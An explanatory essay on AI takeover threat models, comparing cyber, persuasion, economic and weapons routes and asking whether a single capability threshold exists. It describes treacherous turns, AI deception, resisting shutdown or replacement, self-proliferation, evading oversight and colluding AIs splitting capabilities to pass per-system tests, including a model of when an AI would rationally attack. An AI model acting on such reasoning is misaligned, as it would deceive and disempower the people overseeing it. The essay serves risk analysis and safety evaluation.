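# Different routes to AI takeover: what each would require, and whether one capability threshold exists

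## What an AI takeover is and why its requirements are disputed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether by force, stealth or the use of power that people gave them. The idea is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced concern about losing control of machines, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey with more than a hundred expert contributors.

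Experts disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) cites Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous", as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him but take the threat seriously. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He gave this estimate in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

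People disagree partly about what an AI takeover would require. A system might take over by hacking, winning over powerful people, getting rich or building weapons, and these routes call for rather different skills. So it is not obvious that a single level of ability separates the systems that could take over from those that could not, though people who discuss the risk often talk as if one does.

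### Takeover, extinction, catastrophe and coup

Wells quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals are in charge of Earth, much as humans are today. Under this definition, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Bales defines takeover more narrowly, as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. His definition excludes a world that AI has merely made too complex for people to understand or steer.

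Bales distinguishes several losses that "disempower" can cover. People suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life, and disenfranchisement when humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover, as used here, is closest to disenfranchisement, and people could still live fairly comfortably under it. Bales also argues that AI systems could become very powerful without humanity losing power in every one of these senses, and that the most radical losses would require extremely strong AI systems. A powerful AI system may therefore still be unable to take over.

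In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power. He excludes power that they acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. This exclusion affects whether there appears to be a single capability threshold, because a system that people give power to, here called a handover, does not need the skills to seize it. A definition that excludes every handover therefore makes takeover look harder than one that includes handovers people later regret and cannot reverse. The wider definition is more useful for comparing routes.

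An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what their developers intended) did take over, about half of all living people would die, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. Most of the extinction risk in his estimate comes from industrial expansion that makes the planet uninhabitable. Sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight concern for human survival might be enough to save them. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the systems would have at least that much concern. His extinction estimate depends heavily on this guess about motives, and one reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10–15%.

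Christiano thinks a takeover in which nobody died would still end human self-determination. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, likewise treats permanent, involuntary disempowerment as the central concern and extinction as its classic version. The AI developer Anthropic has written the distinction into the "constitution" for its Claude models, which requires them not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026).

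The opposite case is a catastrophe without a takeover. An AI system might try to seize power and fail, killing a great many people but leaving humanity in charge.

People might also use AI to seize power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Such a coup disempowers nearly everyone, but some humans still rule. It is harder to distinguish from an AI takeover if the new ruler is a figurehead for the systems that put him in power.

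### Two kinds of advantage, and loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term for being strong enough to take over, a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a technological or other lead large enough for "complete world domination". The lead is relative to the rest of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be no use for that today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may also have to be safe from any future attack.

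Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, thought this bar too high for many purposes. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he proposed the *major strategic advantage*, one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". By catastrophic he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. A system could plausibly reach this level long before it could rule anything. It might not even need to be especially clever, since, as Sotala remarks, a person of ordinary intelligence can start a world war if authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal. The failed bid for power described above would most likely come from a system with a major but not a decisive advantage.

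Governments and companies tend to prefer the term *loss of control*. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Others define it as having "no clear path" to regaining control. The term is broader than takeover. If a system copied itself across thousands of servers and nobody could find and delete the copies, it would be out of control in this sense even if governments, armies and markets went on much as before.

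Definitions of "loss of control" also vary, even though the term appears in legislation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether the loss is permanent and on how capable a system must be to cause it. Some writers tie it to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", which leaves the disputed threshold unspecified. Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the example. They leave human disempowerment out of their scale because they consider it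 too uncertain, so a takeover that people survived has no clear place on it.

### What a system can do, what it tends to do and what it is in a position to do

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for AI systems to escape human control. The systems must have the abilities to undermine that control (capability) and a tendency to use those abilities to do so (propensity). People must also have deployed the systems where they have the access and opportunity to act.

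A system can easily have one of these factors without the others. One model may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software but never look for one, while another may look for flaws at every chance but run on a machine with no connection to any bank. Stix and colleagues divide the last factor further, into the setting in which a system works, its *affordances* (the tools and resources it can use) and its *permissions* (what it is allowed to do with them).

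What each route to takeover requires is a question about capability. It assumes, for argument's sake, a system that wants control, and answering it cannot establish whether such a system will exist. Here, a system "wants" control if its behaviour reliably pushes towards it, whether or not the system has an inner life. This is a large assumption, and Bales, who grants it for his own argument, guesses that AI will not in fact seek power insatiably. But Carlsmith makes a good case for separating whether AI could take over from whether it would try. Someone may find it silly to think that AI could ever disempower humanity, and still admit that if it could, everything would depend on its choosing not to.

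Opportunity is harder to set aside, because both kinds of strategic advantage are relative to the world's defences, and permissions can substitute for skill. For example, a system that already runs a bank's payments does not have to break into the bank. Any claim that a route needs a certain level of ability therefore rests on unstated assumptions about the defences the system would face and the permissions it would have.

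### When would such a system act?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. Its earlier good behaviour was not evidence of good aims, because a system that was only waiting would have behaved the same way.

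The turn can also happen without a long plot. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years the only way to do so is to be useful and pleasant. It has nothing to hide until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage by then, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until nobody can resist.

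All this depends on what "strong enough" means. On the simplest reading, a rebellion would fail before a certain moment and succeed after it. Christiano sometimes talks this way. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down. He expects that people would lose the ability to control the systems they were producing at some point during such a rapid rise. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, even quite different abilities might arrive so close together that a single date would be precise enough for all of them.

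However, an AI may gain the abilities relevant to takeover at several different moments. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes the capability an agent needs to take what it wants by force from the capability it needs to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. The ability to resist could come much earlier, since a copy hidden on a rented server may survive a shutdown order even if it could not defeat an army.

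Sotala adds that a system might act before it was likely to win. Suppose two AI systems could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely it is that the other moves first. Each should then act when its own chance of success is highest, even if that chance is still low. A system that doesn't want to rule might also rebel to get free of its developers and guard against stronger rivals.

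The number of capability thresholds matters to anyone trying to prevent a takeover. If there is only one, testers could in principle track general ability and treat any system below the threshold as too weak to succeed. If there are several, a system might be very bad at designing weapons but already dangerous on a computer network, so a reassuring test result in one area would be little evidence of safety in the others. Weaker systems might also try early and fail, which would give people much more warning than a single sharp threshold would, though the failed attempts could do great harm.

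### Four routes and two questions

A route is a way of reaching takeover, named after its main means. On the cyber route, AI systems break into computers to spread, steal what they need and disable whatever could stop them. On the persuasion route, they get people with power to act for them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's description of how a system could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. On the economic route, AI systems accumulate money, companies and infrastructure until people can no longer overrule them. On the weapons route, they develop new weapons or gain control of existing ones, then use them or threaten to.

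Real attempts would probably combine these routes. For example, an AI could use stolen money to hire people, or persuade people to give it access that it couldn't get by hacking. The routes are still worth separating because each depends on different *component capabilities*, which are single abilities such as planning over long periods or finding weaknesses in software. A route's *bundle* is the full set of abilities it needs, each at the required level. The *bottleneck* is the last of these abilities to reach its required level, and it determines when the route becomes possible. If AI systems learned to find software flaws years before they could run a long operation unaided, planning would be the bottleneck on the cyber route, and getting better at finding flaws would not make that route possible any sooner.

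Nobody has an agreed list of what goes into any of these bundles. Bengio and colleagues offer a selection of abilities relevant to loss of control:

- acting autonomously towards goals
- deception
- working out what other people believe and want
- awareness of the system's own situation, such as whether it is under test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- making and maintaining copies of itself

They add that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough, and at what level. The selection also does not sort the abilities by route, though persuasion, for example, is plainly central to winning over a general and perhaps marginal to breaking into a data centre.

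Researchers disagree about whether a single capability threshold for AI takeover exists. Bostrom's account of a superintelligence's abilities suggests that one threshold might determine whether an AI could take over, while Sotala has argued that different combinations of narrower abilities could be just as dangerous.

The other question is whether every route requires deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI's aims and actions. Deception seems necessary for a treacherous turn, because people would soon switch off a weak system that announced its plans. It may not be necessary on other routes. A system may not form such plans until it is already too strong to stop, and one that people willingly put in charge may have little to conceal.

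## The view that one threshold decides

The case for a single threshold starts from the idea that most other kinds of power depend on intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom suggested that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, since someone had to think of every invention. If so, machines that supplied much more and much better thinking would speed up weapons research, business, hacking and politics at roughly the same time. It would then matter little which route a system preferred, because a system that became capable of one would soon be capable of the others.

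### Six superpowers, and the one that could supply the rest

In the book, Bostrom names six *cognitive superpowers* that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
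- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping
- technology research, for inventing weapons, ways of watching people or spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning whatever a takeover would cost

An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that hacked better than any human would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with their own AI tools, could still keep it out.

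Four of the six match the four routes fairly closely, and Bostrom accepts that AI systems could have very different mixtures of skills. That seems to suggest several thresholds, but he argues for one because of intelligence amplification, a system's ability to improve its own intelligence. He writes in *Superintelligence* that this ability puts all other intellectual abilities "within a system's indirect reach". The system can develop new skills as it needs them, including ones that people don't expect of computers, such as empathy and political acumen. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at dealing with people could therefore make itself good at that too.

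In Bostrom's takeover scenario, human programmers at first do most of the work of improving a "seed AI", which becomes steadily more helpful. Once the system does most of this work itself, it improves very quickly (*recursive self-improvement*) and perhaps gains whichever superpowers it lacked. The treacherous turn comes only after that, when the system prepares in secret and then acts openly. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* presents self-improvement as one of many ways a takeover might happen, but in Bostrom's scenario it leads to all the others.

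On this view, the single threshold is the ability to automate AI research. AI research is intellectual work, so a good enough AI can do it. Once AI does it better than people, the next system arrives sooner and is better at research too. Hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design are also largely intellectual skills, so a system that is very good at AI research can train itself in whichever of them it lacks. Suppose AI would otherwise take two years to become good enough at hacking for a takeover, and six years to become good enough at persuasion. If automated research begins next January and can supply any missing skill within two months, AI will be good enough at both by March, instead of reaching them four years apart.

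The one explicit threshold Bostrom names in the chapter is the *wise singleton sustainability threshold*. A set of abilities passes it if a patient, well-coordinated agent with those abilities and no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks this threshold is low enough that human intelligence already passes it, as do some sets of skills that are strong in only a few areas. It is not a threshold for AI takeover, because an AI attempting a takeover does have opponents and could lose to them even if it were well above the threshold.

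### How a smooth rise could produce a sharp change

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds and take off. They compare AI progress to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more but runs away if the average is slightly above one, even though the underlying physics is the same.

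Similar arithmetic applies to research. Suppose one improvement in AI makes possible a further improvement *r* times as large, which makes possible another *r* times as large as that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement. With *r* = 0.5, one unit of progress by humans becomes two, and with *r* = 0.9 it becomes ten. At *r* = 1 the sum has no limit, though in reality a shortage of chips or something else would eventually stop the growth. So raising *r* from 0.9 to 1 makes far more difference than raising it from 0 to 0.9.

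Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but very similar inside, and that difference was enough to get humans to the moon. Bostrom uses the same comparison, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to it in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Davis wrote that brains had already grown much more before humans appeared, with no such gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as a man does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice and mice still get by perfectly well. One reader replied that an AI like the elephant might be a sign that one like the man would soon follow.

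Yudkowsky and Soares are less committed to a single threshold than their analogies suggest. They say nobody knows what took humans across the threshold, and that it may have been a mixture of factors, each of which had to be "good enough". If so, the jump would come when the last factor became good enough. Their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds either. They assume only that AI systems will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Thresholds worry them because a sudden jump would leave people less time to react.

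### Thresholds in company policy and among researchers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes AI capabilities progressing, or expects them to progress, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks it already has.

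Doubled speed is a warning sign, and reaching it does not mean that a takeover has become possible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate commitments on biological and cyber weapons. These are largely meant to stop people misusing the models, so they reveal little about whether the companies expect an AI to need each ability separately to take over.

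AI researchers take the prospect of automating AI research seriously, but they disagree about whether it offers a usable threshold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry", because self-improvement would improve every capability. Another participant said that it "just speeds up other threat models". The second remark supports a single threshold less than it may seem to, because the routes to takeover could still open one after another, only sooner.

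One participant described something close to a single threshold, which he called a "bootstrapping level". To reach it, a model has to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers. He argued that human time would then stop limiting progress.

Field and colleagues also asked about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Participants were split. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. A high benchmark score, which anyone can check, may not mean runaway progress is close. "Autonomous self-improvement" is nearer to what people fear, but it is hard to measure. One company researcher thought AI might cross such a line and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most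 trustworthy". Several sceptics preferred requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom were recommended by other participants, and they finished before the evidence from 2026 was available. Views also seem to depend heavily on affiliation. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

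### Does research skill turn into everything else?

Part of the appeal of the single-threshold view may come from ambiguity in the word "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom uses the word in three ways: for the ability to do most mental tasks humans can do, for a single measurable quantity, and for skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a single quantity, a system that raises it gets better at everything at once. But a system may have to build each ability separately if intelligence is a collection of them, and some could take much longer than others.

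An AI could also use abilities other than research to gain the rest. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that an AI with extraordinary powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. An AI with ordinary social skills and a lot of money, gained through hacking or business, could probably do the same, and it could also hire hackers. These additional ways to get from one ability to another may support the idea that the routes open close together. But they also mean that monitoring research ability alone could miss a system that starts with a different ability.

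Still, these conversions are not equally powerful, which is a decent reason to treat research ability as special. AI companies already spend enormous sums on research and employ many of the best people in the field. A system rich or charming enough to recruit a few hundred more researchers would add fairly little to that effort. But a system that could do the research itself could run thousands of copies day and night.

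Conversion also takes time, and some skills take longer than others. An AI can practise programming millions of times inside a data centre because a computer can check whether each program works. It cannot practise winning over a general in the same way, because even a simulated general would be useful only if the AI knew a lot about real ones. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that a system could not get sensitive military and government information until people trusted it. Projects that need trial and error in the outside world are also slow, and a competitor might overtake the system in the meantime.

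Factories are the clearest case of delay. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast physical production could grow, assumes that AI has already automated all mental work, so any research threshold has already been passed. It estimates that, even then, human workers directed by AI would take a few years to raise physical output tenfold. Fully automated robot factories, using current physical technology, could then double in number about once a year. Nanotechnology might eventually allow doublings in days or weeks. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and ten weeks at one a week. An AI that needed its own robot economy to take over could be ready years later than one that needed only software.

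Skill at research does not bring legal standing or trust either. However clever a system is, it cannot simply own a company or sign a contract in its own name, and a defence ministry might not give it access to anything. It would have to find people to act for it, or bypass them.

People who hold the single-threshold view reply that a large enough lead makes these delays short. One commenter on *The industrial explosion* thought the essay was "systematically too slow" and underrated superintelligence. Another suggested that AI systems could use biology to build quickly. Small creatures that bred as fast as fruit flies could produce a vast amount of living matter, which would then merge and transform into large working robots. The biological proposal is wildly speculative, but the general point is reasonable, since estimates based on current technology may be a poor guide to what a system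 that can invent new technology could do.

A system might also use machines that already exist. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots' usefulness is currently limited mainly by their "brains" and only secondarily by their bodies. If she is right, better software could make robots useful without any new hardware. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. That would leave no time for robot factories to double repeatedly, so a takeover that soon would have to rely mostly on existing equipment and institutions.

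Holders of the view also care about the size of the lead and how it changes. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) found that people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect everyone to lose control of it reason the same way about the lead. Both groups think that once AI does most AI research, the leader only pulls further ahead. AI may also ease shortages of chips and energy by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

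Delay matters less to a system with a growing lead, because its rivals do not catch up while the factories are being built. But people may still be able to shut the system down in the meantime, so it may not have a year to wait, however clever it is. To get that year, it must already be able to hide, defend itself or keep people's goodwill, and these are among the abilities that, under the argument, it was supposed to gain later. The reply therefore seems fairly strong for skills that a system can acquire inside a data centre, and weaker for anything that depends on heavy machinery or people's consent.

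### AI research by AI in 2026

AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

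METR's estimate comes from an index that combines benchmark results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*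 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the whole case for this.

To double the rate of AI progress, research work must more than double in speed. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If progress rose with the square root of research speed, for example, research would have to go four times as fast to double progress.

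These results surprised even people who had expected fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Before METR's findings, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

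However, a doubling of speed does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining, because very good tools could double the pace only once. For progress to sustain itself, each new model has to speed up research again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

It is even less clear how soon faster AI research would supply the other abilities needed for a takeover. METR's main estimate covers tasks with clear specifications, and models are strongest on these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. But the models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations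 of AI, its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits what many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Training works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. Much of what a takeover might require is closer to the work that is harder to automate, since nobody can quickly check whether a political strategy is sound or an official's trust will last. Better AI research might produce better ways to train such skills. If that happens quickly, models' judgement should start to catch up with their coding within months, and the case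 for a single threshold will be much stronger.

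## The view that each route needs its own bundle of capabilities

People worry about superintelligence because, by assumption, it would have every ability needed to take over the world. Kaj Sotala points out that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at most things, including AI research. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and warns that people who watch only for superintelligence may overlook a "dumb" AI that has them.

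Some critics dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence is not a single quantity. Sotala replies that an AI needs to be superior only in the dimensions people have reason to care about. The critics' premise arguably strengthens his case, since abilities that develop separately could become dangerous one at a time.

### Many routes, and several requirements on each

Sotala began making this case in blog posts in 2016. Critics had complained that takeover stories depend on a long series of events, such as the AI escaping, becoming powerful and avoiding detection, and that the story fails if any one of them doesn't happen. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala answered that there are several possible paths to takeover and any one could be enough, so people would have to block them all.

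Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether takeover has one route or several. If a takeover needs five things to happen in turn, each with a 50% chance, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If there are instead four routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%. The 34% figure assumes the routes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because several of them probably rely on the same abilities.

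An AI needs only one route to take over, but it needs every capability in that route's bundle. A missing capability therefore rules out takeover only if every route requires it. Having many possible routes doesn't make takeover likely by itself, since the AI might lack at least one capability for each.

The 2016 post lists four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage. In a hardware overhang, someone discovers how to build general AI when there are already enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, which then design even faster ones. In an intelligence explosion, AI makes itself smarter. The fourth way is a gradual transfer of power to AI as people automate more of society. Sotala's 2018 chapter adds crucial capabilities, which could make an AI dangerous without any of these four. He concentrates on social manipulation,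 cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumes there are others.

He chose these three because they could do major damage, but an AI that can do major damage may still be unable to take over. The chapter, also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), points out that a pandemic threatens everyone, so an AI that depends on the human economy for electricity would endanger its own supply by causing one. It would be freer to attack if it could rebuild infrastructure, target its attacks precisely or rely on machines that already ran without people. Skill at biological warfare could therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would be only one of the capabilities needed for a takeover.

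The level of capability an AI needs also depends on the world's defences, as Sotala notes about biological weapons. These defences differ between routes, so there is little reason to expect the required levels to be the same.

The abilities also develop unevenly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes cyber operations as unusually favourable to AI because they take place entirely online and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. In other areas, AI needs more than skill. It can write any amount of propaganda, but it also needs an audience and access to platforms to gain political influence. Making a pathogen takes biological materials and physical experiments, even though AI can give sophisticated laboratory advice.

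In a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described a similar unevenness in earlier AI agents. They could solve many coding problems that take people an hour but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

### When an AI would turn on people

Sotala's chapter also asks how capable an AI would have to be before attacking people made sense to it. He uses a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman. Let *P* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let *U* be how much it values each outcome. A rational AI attacks if

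*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation).

As long as it prefers success to failure, this is the same as

*P* > [*U*(cooperation) − *U*(failure)] / [*U*(success) − *U*(failure)].

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it learns that its developers are about to replace it, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough. If cooperation is still worth 60 but the AI could hide safely after a failed attempt, failure might be worth 50, and any chance above 20% would be enough.

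The AI's goals affect both these numbers and which route it would choose. An AI that cared only about some narrow project might accept enormous destruction. One that valued the happiness of living people would have much more reason to avoid mass death, and might need more sophisticated skills to take over gently. An AI with easily satisfied goals might gain little from attacking.

If rivals might take over first, cooperation becomes less valuable to an AI, which lowers the threshold. An AI could use allies to protect itself from retaliation, or control an organisation that people cannot attack without huge collateral damage. It might also use threats to gain resources long before it could rule. All this assumes that the AI acts rationally, and Sotala warns that an irrational one might attack even when it had little to gain.

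Two of Sotala's example scenarios show how far apart the capability thresholds could be. In "The classic takeover," which is essentially Bostrom's scenario, a single AI improves itself very quickly, escapes onto the internet, and turns on people only when it is extremely capable and has a decisive strategic advantage.

In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many groups build AI systems that do not share human values and are not yet enormously capable. Several rebel despite poor chances, because waiting would let stronger rivals act first, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. These systems have only a major strategic advantage, and it takes little for them to turn on people.

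This is good evidence that AI could become *catastrophic* at very different levels of ability. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because people win in the second scenario. Still, many unlikely attempts can add up. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. In practice, the first failure would probably put people on guard, but Sotala worries that a failed attack could also weaken institutions and make it harder to coordinate against the next one.

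Sotala (2016) doubts in *AI risk model* that people could safely play AIs off against each other, since people might be harmed in the conflict. He also describes AIs that share the same goals and coordinate better than people can, although none of them is superintelligent. Such a group could divide the capabilities needed for a takeover among its members, with one system hacking and another winning over officials. Testing each system separately might then find none that could take over alone.

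### Nine dangerous capabilities

In 2023, twenty-one researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, including Bengio and Christiano, drew up a list of abilities for developers to test. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine "dangerous capabilities":

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and avoiding detection once inside
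- **Deception:** making people believe false statements, predicting how a lie will affect them and keeping track of what to withhold
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- **Political strategy:** planning how to gain and use influence among many competing actors
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones
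- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- **AI development:** building new AI systems or improving existing ones at dangerous tasks
- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is an AI, and whether it is in training, under test or in real use
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping its local environment, earning money, renting computers and running other AI systems

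Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these abilities, and called for research into which combinations would be most dangerous. They also noted that a model may not need every ability itself, because a user, hired workers or another AI system could sometimes supply the missing ones.

They designed the list to cover people misusing AI as well as takeover. Their examples of extreme harm start at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that death toll is far below the ten million in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. A model could therefore be "highly dangerous" by their standard and still be far from able to take over.

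The nine items also overlap. A model that proliferates may have to exploit a software flaw to escape, or get an engineer to help it, so this one ability can include two others on the list. The number of capabilities a route needs therefore depends partly on how someone divides them up.

### Four scenarios and their sets

TakeOverBench is an attempt to turn the list into something closer to a set of bundles. The website uses published benchmark results to track AI progress towards four takeover scenarios (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). Two nonprofits launched it in January 2026: PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs public debate about threats to humanity.

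The front page of TakeOverBench assigns a set of capabilities to each scenario. For each of the two longest sets, it names four capabilities and gives the number remaining.

| Takeover scenario | Capabilities named on the front page | Size of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | 7 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | 6 |
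| Self-improvement | AI development | 1 |
| Collusion between AIs in powerful positions | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy | 3 |

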